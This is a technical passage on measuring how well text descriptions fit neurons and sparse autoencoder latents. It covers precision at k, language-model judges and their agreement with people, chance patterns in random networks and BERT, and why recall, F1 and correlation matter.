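Suppose that 60% of a neuron's top examples are about dogs, 20% are about trains and the rest have nothing in common, and that this mix stays the same however many examples are read. Under the 2014 rules, the neuron fails because "dogs" fits only 36 of 60 examples. Under the *Network Dissection* rules, the label "dogs" passes because it fits most of the examples, 9 of 15. The graduate students would have found two patterns covering 20 of 25 prefixes, a result at the top of their reported range. The SoLU raters would have found one rule that explains 12 of 20 snippets and marked the neuron as not interpretable.

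The 60% from the 2014 study and the 35% from the SoLU study therefore don't show that neurons in image models are easier to understand. They may well be, but the studies also differed in their pass marks, judges and time allowed. The 65% to 80% isn't even a percentage of neurons. Comparisons within a study are safer because the rules stay the same. For example, the gap between SoLU and ordinary neurons is good evidence about SoLU, even if 80% is the wrong pass mark.

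### Language models as judges

Rating by hand is slow. At the SoLU raters' pace of one to two minutes per neuron, one person working full time would need roughly 8 to 15 years to rate the 917,504 lists that Choi and colleagues made for a single Llama model. Most recent studies use a language model as the judge instead, but the judging task varies between studies.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing sparse autoencoder latents, gives a judge instructions that come close to precision at k. The judge sees a description and a numbered list of activating excerpts, with the most strongly activating words in double brackets. It scores each excerpt 1 or 0, and the share of 1s is the precision. The judge also rates from 1 to 5 how specific the description is and whether it gives a single account of the pattern. If a description lists several different meanings, the judge must "score low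 even when each individual example matches one listed word". Without a rule like this, the description "dogs or trains" would raise the hypothetical neuron's precision from 0.60 to 0.80.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, has a judge predict which of 14 excerpts activate a latent. Only two of the excerpts are top examples. Two more come from further down the activation range, with stronger activations more likely to be picked, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions. Because random excerpts rarely activate a given latent, always answering "none" would score about 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.80 on this test is much less impressive than a precision of 0.80.

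### How often models and people agree

*C2R* (2026), a study of how to train better sparse autoencoders, has the closest comparison of human and model judges. Three people read descriptions of 30 latents and predicted which excerpts would activate them, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the same answer as the people 97.3% of the time. The human and model scores for whole latents agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.74.

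Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are the same. If a person and a model each said yes to 5% of the excerpts, they would agree about 90% of the time even if they chose those excerpts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged whether interpretations of 40 latents were plausible, and they agreed on 37 (92.5%). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.83. This implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance alone. An automated score matched each researcher's pass or fail decisions on more than 92% of the latents, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. However, they were judging an overall account of what each latent does, rather than marking excerpts one at a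 time.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared people and models on a task that uses no description of the latent. The judge sees five excerpts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the fifth. Across 56 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with a human judge's. On a set of 40 latents, two people's results had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had correlations of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The figures for the 40 latents are rough because each person answered only three to five questions per latent.

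The choice of model matters a lot. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, picked the right excerpt 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its results correlated with the human ones at only 0.64.

Models also tended to agree with each other more than with people. Claude's results had a correlation of 0.91 with those of Alibaba's QwQ 32B and 0.84 with the human results. Part of the gap probably comes from noise, since the person answered 10 to 20 questions per latent and the models answered 100. But models may also make the same mistakes, which would make a second model a poor check on the first. *C2R* reports that scores from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had correlations above 0.81. This suggests that the choice between those two models makes little difference, but it is weak evidence that either reads descriptions as a person would.

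Judges seem to agree most when the question is well defined. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used model judges to grade explanations of circuits, which are groups of components that work together. Kappa between people and models was 0.86 for task accuracy and 0.75 for the quality of a description, but only 0.48 for whether a plan to validate an explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another on that last question.

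*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. For each of 100 descriptions, three graduate students and a model picked which of three sets of texts matched it. The model passed against all three students, though the test gives it an allowance of 0.15 because it is much cheaper than a student. This task, too, was to choose between sets of texts, which a judge can do well while being careless about individual examples.

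### Loose matches

The mistake that matters most for precision at k is accepting an example that only loosely fits. Some researchers make this more likely through their instructions. *DLM-Scope*, for example, tells its judge not to be overly specific. That makes sense if descriptions are short and clumsy, but it also raises the scores of vague descriptions.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), human annotators compared a new text with several that activated a latent and rated it indistinguishable, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. They gave one of the top two ratings to 23 of the 24 new texts that also activated the latent, and one of the bottom two to all 16 that had been written for a different latent. These clear cases were easy, but a judge who can only answer yes or no has to draw a line somewhere between "closely related" and "weakly related", and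 two sensible judges may draw it in different places.

High overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement on borderline cases. In *C2R*, 97.3% agreement on 450 predictions leaves about 12 disagreements per person. If only 30 of the excerpts were borderline and all 12 disagreements fell on those, the person and the model would have disagreed on 40% of the borderline cases. Tigges and colleagues used a judge that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active. That figure may also hide errors on borderline cases, because the comparison was with random text, which contains few of them.

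Model judges sometimes score too low. Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly rated latents as more interpretable than Claude did. Their task gives the judge no description to read too loosely, and a judge who misses the pattern picks the wrong excerpt, which lowers the score. When a judge marks examples against a description, reading it too loosely can raise the score. The clearest measurement of that error is still the 2024 check by Mondal and colleagues, in which an older model accepted about a fifth of the non-matches.

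The evidence on model judges is therefore encouraging but limited for precision at k. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies reports how often a person and a model agree when both mark a neuron's top 20 or 50 examples one by one. Until one does, it would be a sensible precaution to follow the circuit study, which used two model judges and kept the lower of their two scores. One lenient judge is then less likely to inflate a result, although this won't help if both are lenient in the same way.

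## When the top examples suggest a false pattern

A description can fit nearly all of a neuron's top examples and still be misleading, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Sometimes the examples fit by chance. In other cases, the pattern is real but comes from the corpus or from how the network groups similar texts, and almost any other unit would show an equally clear pattern.

### Choosing a description after seeing the examples

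Suppose 30% of the excerpts in a corpus mention a person by name. If a neuron's top five examples were five random excerpts, the chance that all five mentioned a person by name would be 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. A researcher who had predicted this pattern before seeing the examples would have good evidence that the list wasn't random.

Researchers usually write the description after reading the examples. In effect, they go through many candidates, such as people, places, dates, questions and quoted speech, and keep the one that fits best. With 1,000 independent candidates, each with a base rate of 0.3, about 2.4 would fit all of five random examples on average, and the chance that at least one would fit is 91%. The same problem arises when a researcher would have noticed any of 1,000 patterns, even without consciously considering each one.

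Real candidates overlap. For example, an excerpt that mentions a politician also mentions a person. Overlap makes perfect fits cluster without changing their expected number, so the chance of getting at least one is below 91%.

A longer list makes luck much less likely. For a description with base rate b, the chance of fitting at least m of k random examples is the sum of C(k, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(k − j) for j from m to k, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from k. With b = 0.3 and a score of 0.80:

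| Examples that fit | Chance for one description | Expected number among 1,000 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.031 | 31 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.0016 | 1.6 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.0000056 | 0.006 |
| 40 of 50 | 4 × 10^−13 | 4 × 10^−10 |

When 40 of 50 examples must fit, luck is negligible even across a whole model. If researchers tried 1,000 such descriptions on each of the 917,504 lists that Choi and colleagues made for Llama, they should expect about 0.0004 lucky fits in total, compared with about 5,000 when 16 of 20 examples must fit.

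These figures assume that the examples are independent, but top examples often aren't. Suppose a top 50 consists of five groups of ten very similar texts, so that a description fits either all of a group or none of it. A description then needs to fit only four groups to reach 40 of 50, and about 31 of the 1,000 descriptions would do so by chance. Removing exact duplicates would still leave ten posts from the same forum thread. A larger k doesn't correct for a skewed corpus. If every text is a product review, "opinions about a product" will fit the top 50 of any neuron.

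The same problem arises when researchers start with a concept and search for the unit that matches it best. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) searched 73,728 latents from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, for the best match to each concept, then used that latent alone to classify texts. In one comparison, accuracy was 0.70 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.65 with one whose input weights they had fixed at random values. Guessing would give 0.50. They conclude that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

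### One neuron, three patterns

A pattern can be much too strong to be luck and still depend on the corpus, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages selected for a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's last layer outputs 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

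On Quora, neuron 221's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggests a clear description of the neuron, but none of the three descriptions fits the other two lists.

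To see how common this was, annotators read lists of ten sentences. Each list was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a sum of all 768 numbers with random weights), or ten random sentences. Two annotators read each list, knowing which corpus it came from but not which kind of list it was. A pattern had to fit at least three of the ten sentences to count.

| Kind of list | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences that fit a pattern |
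|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

Readers who choose a description after seeing the sentences can find a pattern even in random ones. When annotators found a pattern in ten random sentences, it fit about five of them on average, which is a precision at 10 of about 0.5 with no neuron involved. A single reader would have found a pattern in about a third of these random lists. Geva and colleagues' study lacked this kind of baseline. Readers also differ a lot, as one BERT annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 lists and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 lists.

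The neurons' lists had patterns far more often than lists of random sentences did, so luck can't explain most of them. But lists from random directions had patterns just as often as the neurons' lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this is because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one sentence is extreme in some direction, sentences like it probably are too, so the top ten in any direction will tend to be a cluster of related sentences. In support of this, they found that lists with patterns looked more like a sentence and its nearest neighbours than lists without patterns did.

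A few unusual sentences also appear in many neurons' top-ten lists. For Quora, the 768 neurons' lists have 7,680 places in total, and the most unusual 1% of sentences fill 48% of them. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is on 56 lists. The problem persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences, so these outliers aren't the main cause.

The patterns change between corpora because the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's output, so a neuron's top examples come from a different cluster in each corpus. A simple classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

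Some patterns hold across all four corpora. The researchers tested whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, this was true for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. So the neurons carry some general information, but looking at their ten top sentences is a poor way to find it.

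The 82% figure may not carry over to other models, because these 768 outputs summarise whole sentences and aren't MLP neurons.

### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also look for patterns in a network with random weights, which can't have learned any concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. In some versions they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread, and in others they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they used a trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

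For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents from their top examples. It then read each description alongside excerpts with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores for trained and random networks were similar across model sizes and layers, while the control stayed near 0.5.

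In the largest model, ten randomly chosen latents from layers 0 to 16 had average scores of 0.92 in the trained network, 0.83 in the random network with trained embeddings, and 0.51 in the control. Ten latents are too few to estimate the gap between the first two reliably.

Many latents in the random networks respond to a single token. In one untrained network, the top three excerpts for a latent all contain "trainers", but one is about staff at a tennis club, one about machines for medical training and one about Asics shoes. A latent in another random network responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. Heap and colleagues didn't measure precision at k, but latents like these would probably score very high, since "contains the word 'trainers'" fits all three of the first latent's excerpts.

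Trained networks have latents of this kind too, but they also have more abstract ones. One latent in layer 20 of the trained model, which scored 0.90, responds to parts of people's names, including Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens, and found that the spread grew in later layers of the trained networks but not in the random ones. An average score doesn't show this difference, because descriptions of a single word and of a broader idea can score equally well.

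Korznikov and colleagues restricted the sparse autoencoder without changing the language model it was trained on. Each latent has input weights, which determine when it is active, and output weights, which determine what it contributes to the rebuilt activations. They compared ordinary latents with latents whose output weights had to stay close to random starting values. A language model described 200 latents of each kind and then predicted which of 100 excerpts would activate them, half of which did. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the ordinary latents and 0.88 for the restricted ones.

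That near-tie is less damaging than it looks, because the input weights were still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the input weights at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The ordinary latents averaged 0.90, so at least two-thirds of them must have scored that high. Still, a judge who guessed would reach 0.7 on 100 excerpts only about once in 25,000 tries, so a fair number of random directions in a trained model respond to something that a short description can capture.

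### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that similar errors are common in research on neural networks, and that the false result in the salmon study is comparatively easy to fix with a standard correction. A large k largely prevents this kind of error in precision at k. It's harder to deal with results that are far better than guessing but no better than those from a random network.

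For example, the paper trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations in each layer of BERT. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. The paper then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer.

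The test behind this comparison works for any score. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value, which is low when random networks rarely do as well as the real one, is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose 40% of a network's neurons reach a precision at 50 of 0.90, and researchers repeat the whole procedure on 20 random copies of the network. If no copy reaches 40%, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three copies do, the p-value is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the 40% is weak evidence that training made the neurons easier to describe.

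Comparing whole networks or layers is more practical than testing neurons one at a time. With 100 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, and about 4,500 of Llama's 458,752 neurons would reach it by chance. Correcting for that many tests would require millions of random copies.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a more fundamental problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. Comparing a network with random ones can't settle which is right. The paper also exempts exploratory work from its requirements, which seems sensible, since someone who reads top examples for ideas about what to test next doesn't need a p-value.

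### Controls and their limits

Testing a description on held-out examples is a good way to catch a match that was only luck. The 2.4 descriptions that fit five random excerpts by luck would each fit only about 30% of new ones. But the test doesn't catch a false pattern caused by a peculiar corpus if the held-out examples come from that same corpus. "Asks about the meaning of a song" might well have passed a test on held-out Quora questions.

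The researchers would have seen that this description was wrong if they had added a second corpus and ranked the two separately. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, a combined top ten would have come entirely from one corpus and looked consistent.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a check that takes less work. It studies neurons that promote a particular next word, using text from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. It reports that each set of top examples comes from at least two of those datasets. The paper acknowledges that this check wouldn't work for a neuron whose highest activations all occur in one kind of text.

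A low score on a second corpus doesn't always mean the description is wrong, since the pattern may hardly occur there. Comparing the activations in the two corpora helps. If they are much weaker in the second, that corpus may contain nothing the neuron responds to. If they are about as strong and the examples share a different pattern, the first description is at best incomplete.

Shuffling descriptions takes even less work. Researchers pair one neuron's description with another neuron's top examples, and have the judge score many such pairs. If a description scores 0.90 on its own neuron and 0.85 on the others, it barely distinguishes that neuron from the others. This test catches lenient judges and descriptions that are too broad, such as "animal" for the neuron in Oikarinen and colleagues' example that responds only to pets. It doesn't remove the advantage of choosing a description after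 seeing the examples, because even a description written for a random list will fit that list better than it fits others. The comparison therefore also needs either held-out examples or descriptions written in the same way for random lists.

Comparing neurons with random directions tests whether a neuron is easier to describe than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. In the BERT experiment, it wasn't. That is a good reason not to treat those neurons as the network's natural units, but it doesn't make the patterns false, because a mixture of neurons can also respond to something real.

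Some units in a random network will also respond consistently to a particular word, because fixed random weights give the same word the same numbers each time. "Contains the word 'trainers'" can therefore be a correct description of a unit, and the judge is right to give it a high score. But that score doesn't show that the network learned anything about trainers. Heap and colleagues similarly say that their result reveals a limit of the scores and doesn't show that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned concepts in trained models.

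Commenters in an online discussion of the experiment, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, also blamed the scoring method. One noted that single-token latents are the easiest to score well on. The commenter added that when Anthropic tried random weights in 2023, it found many single-token latents too, but couldn't make sense of most of the others.

Measuring how much better a trained network does than a random one is therefore more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made this comparison for geography, using a small Pythia model. A simple linear model explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings of place names alone. It still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, and only that difference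 is evidence of what the layers had learned.

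## What a high score leaves untested

A description can match a real pattern in a neuron's top 50 excerpts and still describe the neuron poorly. Suppose researchers run 1,000,000 excerpts through the network, and the Colorado neuron again has a precision at 50 of 0.90. Its activation passes a chosen cut-off on 10,000 excerpts. A text search finds Colorado in 20,000 excerpts, and 4,000 of them also pass the cut-off.

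That leaves 6,000 excerpts that activate the neuron without mentioning Colorado, 16,000 that mention Colorado without activating it, and 974,000 that do neither. Precision (out of the excerpts that activate the neuron) and recall (out of those that fit the description) are then:

Precision = 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.40

Recall = 4,000 / 20,000 = 0.20

Most of the excerpts that activate this "Colorado neuron" don't mention Colorado, and the neuron doesn't activate on four-fifths of the excerpts that do. The top 50 can't reveal either problem because they make up only 0.5% of the activating excerpts. The overall precision would round to 0.40 whether all 50 mentioned Colorado or none did.

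F1 combines precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.27

Correlation can also summarise the match. Give every excerpt a 1 or 0 for whether it activates the neuron, and another 1 or 0 for whether it fits the description. If N is the number of excerpts, A the number that activate the neuron, D the number that fit the description and B the number that do both, the correlation between the two sets of numbers is:

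r = (N × B − A × D) / √(A × D × (N − A) × (N − D)) ≈ 3.80 billion / 13.93 billion ≈ 0.27

A perfect match would give 1. A neuron unrelated to Colorado would give about 0, with about 200 excerpts in both groups by chance. The actual overlap is 20 times as large, so the neuron is related to Colorado, but "mentions Colorado" is far from a full description of the neuron.

Precision at 50 is precision with the cut-off set so high that only 50 excerpts count as active. At that cut-off, recall is 45/20,000, or about 0.002. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision, so a precision of 0.40 also depends on where researchers set the cut-off.

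### Weaker activations and missed examples

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) measured how well descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet fit text at lower activations. For each of four latents, Claude 3 Opus rated the description against about 1,000 activating excerpts, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). The ratings were high for strong activations and fell as the activations weakened. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A latent for transport infrastructure activated weakly on instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts.

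Similar shifts appear in other models. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a latent activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated pictures that activate an image unit to different degrees. Pictures that activate it more weakly mostly show green courts with line markings, often without a ball, while those that activate it most strongly consistently show a tennis ball. According to Cammarata, the Titanic neuron activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines.

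A neuron's weaker examples can also be unrelated to its stronger ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, an image model, that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. The label "skiing" could get a perfect precision at k for this neuron, and the score would not reveal the response to dog-like animals.

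Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weak activations fit less well. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or it may be highest for central examples of an idea and lower for related ones. The autoencoder may have separated ideas imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. Someone has to read a sample of the Colorado neuron's 6,000 misfits to learn why they don't fit. If most are about Denver or Aspen and never name the state, the description is just too literal. If most are recipes, the neuron probably also responds to a second pattern.

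Low recall is harder to detect, because excerpts that fit the pattern but don't activate the latent never appear among the activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested for it by showing 15 excerpts that activate a latent to GPT-4.1-mini and asking for ten new texts of the same kind. The share of new texts that activate the latent is its sensitivity, a form of recall. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

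Human annotators mostly ruled out poor imitation as the cause of those failures. Without knowing which texts were which, they rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Only about 6% of these well-described latents missed at least half of the new texts, which seems encouraging, but the study kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents it sampled. It left out those with too few examples and those that often stopped responding when their examples were shortened. Texts that imitate 15 excerpts also don't cover every way a text can mention Colorado.

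One known cause of low recall is that another unit responds to part of the pattern instead. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific latent for algebra is active. Similarly, the network might register mentions of Denver's football team through another neuron, leaving the Colorado neuron inactive.

### Broader descriptions and base rates

Suppose a researcher changes the description to "mentions a US state". The new description fits 200,000 excerpts, of which 6,000 activate the neuron. Three of the five excerpts in the top 50 that didn't fit the original description mention other states, so 48 of the 50 now fit.

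| | "Mentions Colorado" | "Mentions a US state" |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts that fit | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Excerpts that fit and activate the neuron | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Precision at 50 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| F1 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Correlation | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Precision at 50 ÷ base rate | 45 | 4.8 |

Precision at 50 and overall precision both improve, although the new description is worse. The neuron activates on 20% of excerpts that mention Colorado, 1.1% of those that mention other states but not Colorado (2,000 out of 180,000), and 0.5% of those that mention no state. It distinguishes Colorado from other states far better than it distinguishes other states from text that mentions no state.

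The improvement was almost guaranteed, because every excerpt that mentions Colorado also mentions a US state.

Dividing precision at 50 by the base rate shows how many times as common a pattern is in the top 50 examples as in the whole corpus. This ratio falls as the label gets broader, from 45 for mentions of Colorado to 4.8 for mentions of a US state and 1 for "text", which fits every excerpt.

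This ratio, by contrast, can favour descriptions that are too narrow. Its maximum, 1 divided by the base rate, is 50 for "mentions Colorado" but 2,000 for a description that fits 500 of the million excerpts. If "mentions Aspen" is that rare and fits five of the top 50, its ratio is 0.10/0.0005, or 200. That is much higher than the 45 for "mentions Colorado", even though "mentions Aspen" is wrong for 45 of the top 50 examples. Reporting precision at k alongside the base rate is therefore better than ranking descriptions by the ratio alone.

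### Opposite meanings of precision and recall

The share called precision depends on what is treated as the truth. If the text is the truth, as in information retrieval, the 6,000 activating excerpts that don't mention Colorado are false positives and lower precision, and the 16,000 excerpts that mention Colorado but don't activate the neuron lower recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead check the description against the neuron. Under their approach, the 16,000 are false alarms and the 6,000 are misses, so 0.40 is the recall and 0.20 is the precision. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses "recall" and "precision" the same way.

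| | Share of activating inputs that fit | Share of fitting inputs that activate |
|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval; Zhou and colleagues | Precision | Recall |
| Oikarinen and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Recall | Precision |
| Templeton and colleagues | Specificity | Sensitivity |

Templeton and colleagues' term "specificity" adds another complication because in medicine it means the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies. For the Colorado neuron, that would be 974,000 of the 980,000 excerpts that don't mention Colorado, or 0.99. F1 and correlation avoid the problem because their values are the same whichever side counts as the truth.

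### High-scoring descriptions that fail

Huang and colleagues measured both shares for real neurons. They used descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Each description had a score for how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8.

For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them in sentences. On average, 64% of these sentences activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 also judged that 50% of the text that activated the neuron in a large corpus fit the description. The average F1 was 0.56. A neuron described as "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

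These results are poor for descriptions that had looked among the best, but Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, so weak activations probably account for some of the misfits. Still, pairing the descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so they did contain real information.

Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so a higher score didn't go with a better F1. This is only weak evidence about GPT-4's score in general, because all 300 neurons came from a narrow range of top scores, where differences may be mostly noise. But within that range, a score of 0.95 rather than 0.85 is not a good reason to trust one description more than another.

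Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. GPT-4's score came from ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts do, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. Precision at k uses no random excerpts, so it could never detect the mistake.

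### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues used this weakness to build a general test of the measures. They represent each evaluation with two lists of numbers, one for how strongly each input activates the neuron and one for whether each input fits the description. Almost all of the methods they reviewed differ in the formula that compares the lists, the source of the labels, the size of each input (such as a whole text or a single token), and the set of inputs.

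The choice of formula alone can change which description scores highest. In one example, a neuron that responds only to pets is shown six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three activating pictures, so both have a precision of 1. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" all have a recall of 1, because every picture they fit activates the neuron. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either. "Pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

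To test a measure more systematically, Oikarinen and colleagues start with a neuron's correct description and damage its labels. In the missing-labels test, they randomly remove half of the labels that mark inputs as fitting. In the extra-labels test, they mark randomly chosen other inputs as fitting until the total has doubled. A good measure should fall both times. Applied to the Colorado neuron, the tests would give these average results:

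| | Precision at 50 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Half of the labels removed | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Number of labels doubled | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Precision and precision at 50 don't fall when the number of excerpts labeled as fitting the pattern doubles, because changing a label from non-fitting to fitting can't lower either score. Recall doesn't fall when half of the fitting labels are removed, because the number of fitting excerpts and the number of those that activate the neuron shrink in the same proportion. F1 and correlation fall in both cases.

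Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on neurons and other units from image and language models, as well as on idealised neurons that perfectly matched a concept. To pass, a measure's score had to fall for more than 90% of the units in each test. Five of the 18 measures passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over many cut-offs. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but depends heavily on the neuron's average activation, so it is a riskier choice. The measure behind precision at k failed, as its score fell for 0% of the real units in the test with extra labels.

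Most of the failures come from rare patterns. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the description and the neuron agree, fails this way. "Mentions Colorado" has an accuracy of 0.978 because it agrees with the neuron on 978,000 of the million excerpts. A description that matches no excerpts would score higher, at 0.99, because it would be right about all 990,000 inactive ones.

Adding random examples to the top ones helps less than one might expect. Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. When they added extra labels, the correlation fell for only 60% of units, compared with more than 99% when they sampled uniformly from all the inputs. Suppose someone describes the Colorado neuron as "mentions Colorado or Utah", and 1% of excerpts mention Utah but not Colorado. There is a 78% chance that 25 random excerpts will include none of these, in which case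 adding Utah to the description won't lower the score.

Adding random labels is an artificial way to broaden a description, since real descriptions are too broad in meaningful ways, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also compared measures on units whose correct descriptions they knew, such as the last-layer neurons of a classifier, each of which represents one answer. On a scale where 1 means every correct description outscored every wrong one, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81 and precision 0.67. Last-layer neurons may match single concepts unusually well, so these results are weaker evidence about neurons in the middle of a network.

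Oikarinen and colleagues advise only against relying on a failing measure, such as precision at k, on its own. Precision at k is still a good way to detect a description that is too narrow or wrong, but it needs to be paired with a measure that detects descriptions that are too broad.

### The cost of measuring recall

Researchers often skip recall because precision at 50 needs only 50 judgements, while exact recall needs a label for every excerpt in the corpus.

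Sampling takes less work. If a judge reads 1,000 random excerpts, about 20 will mention Colorado, and about four of those will activate the neuron. The estimated recall of 0.20 matches the true value, but the 95% Wilson interval for four out of 20 runs from 0.08 to 0.42.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest sampling activating inputs at a higher rate, then weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose a judge reads 500 of the 10,000 activating excerpts and 500 of the 990,000 others. Each excerpt in the first group stands for 20, and each in the second stands for 1,980. The judge should find about 200 mentions of Colorado in the first group, representing 4,000 excerpts, and eight in the second, representing 15,840. Estimated recall is then 4,000/19,840, or 0.20. The precision estimate is good, but the recall estimate still depends on the few mentions found in the second group. With four or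 12 of them instead of eight, it would be 0.34 or 0.14.

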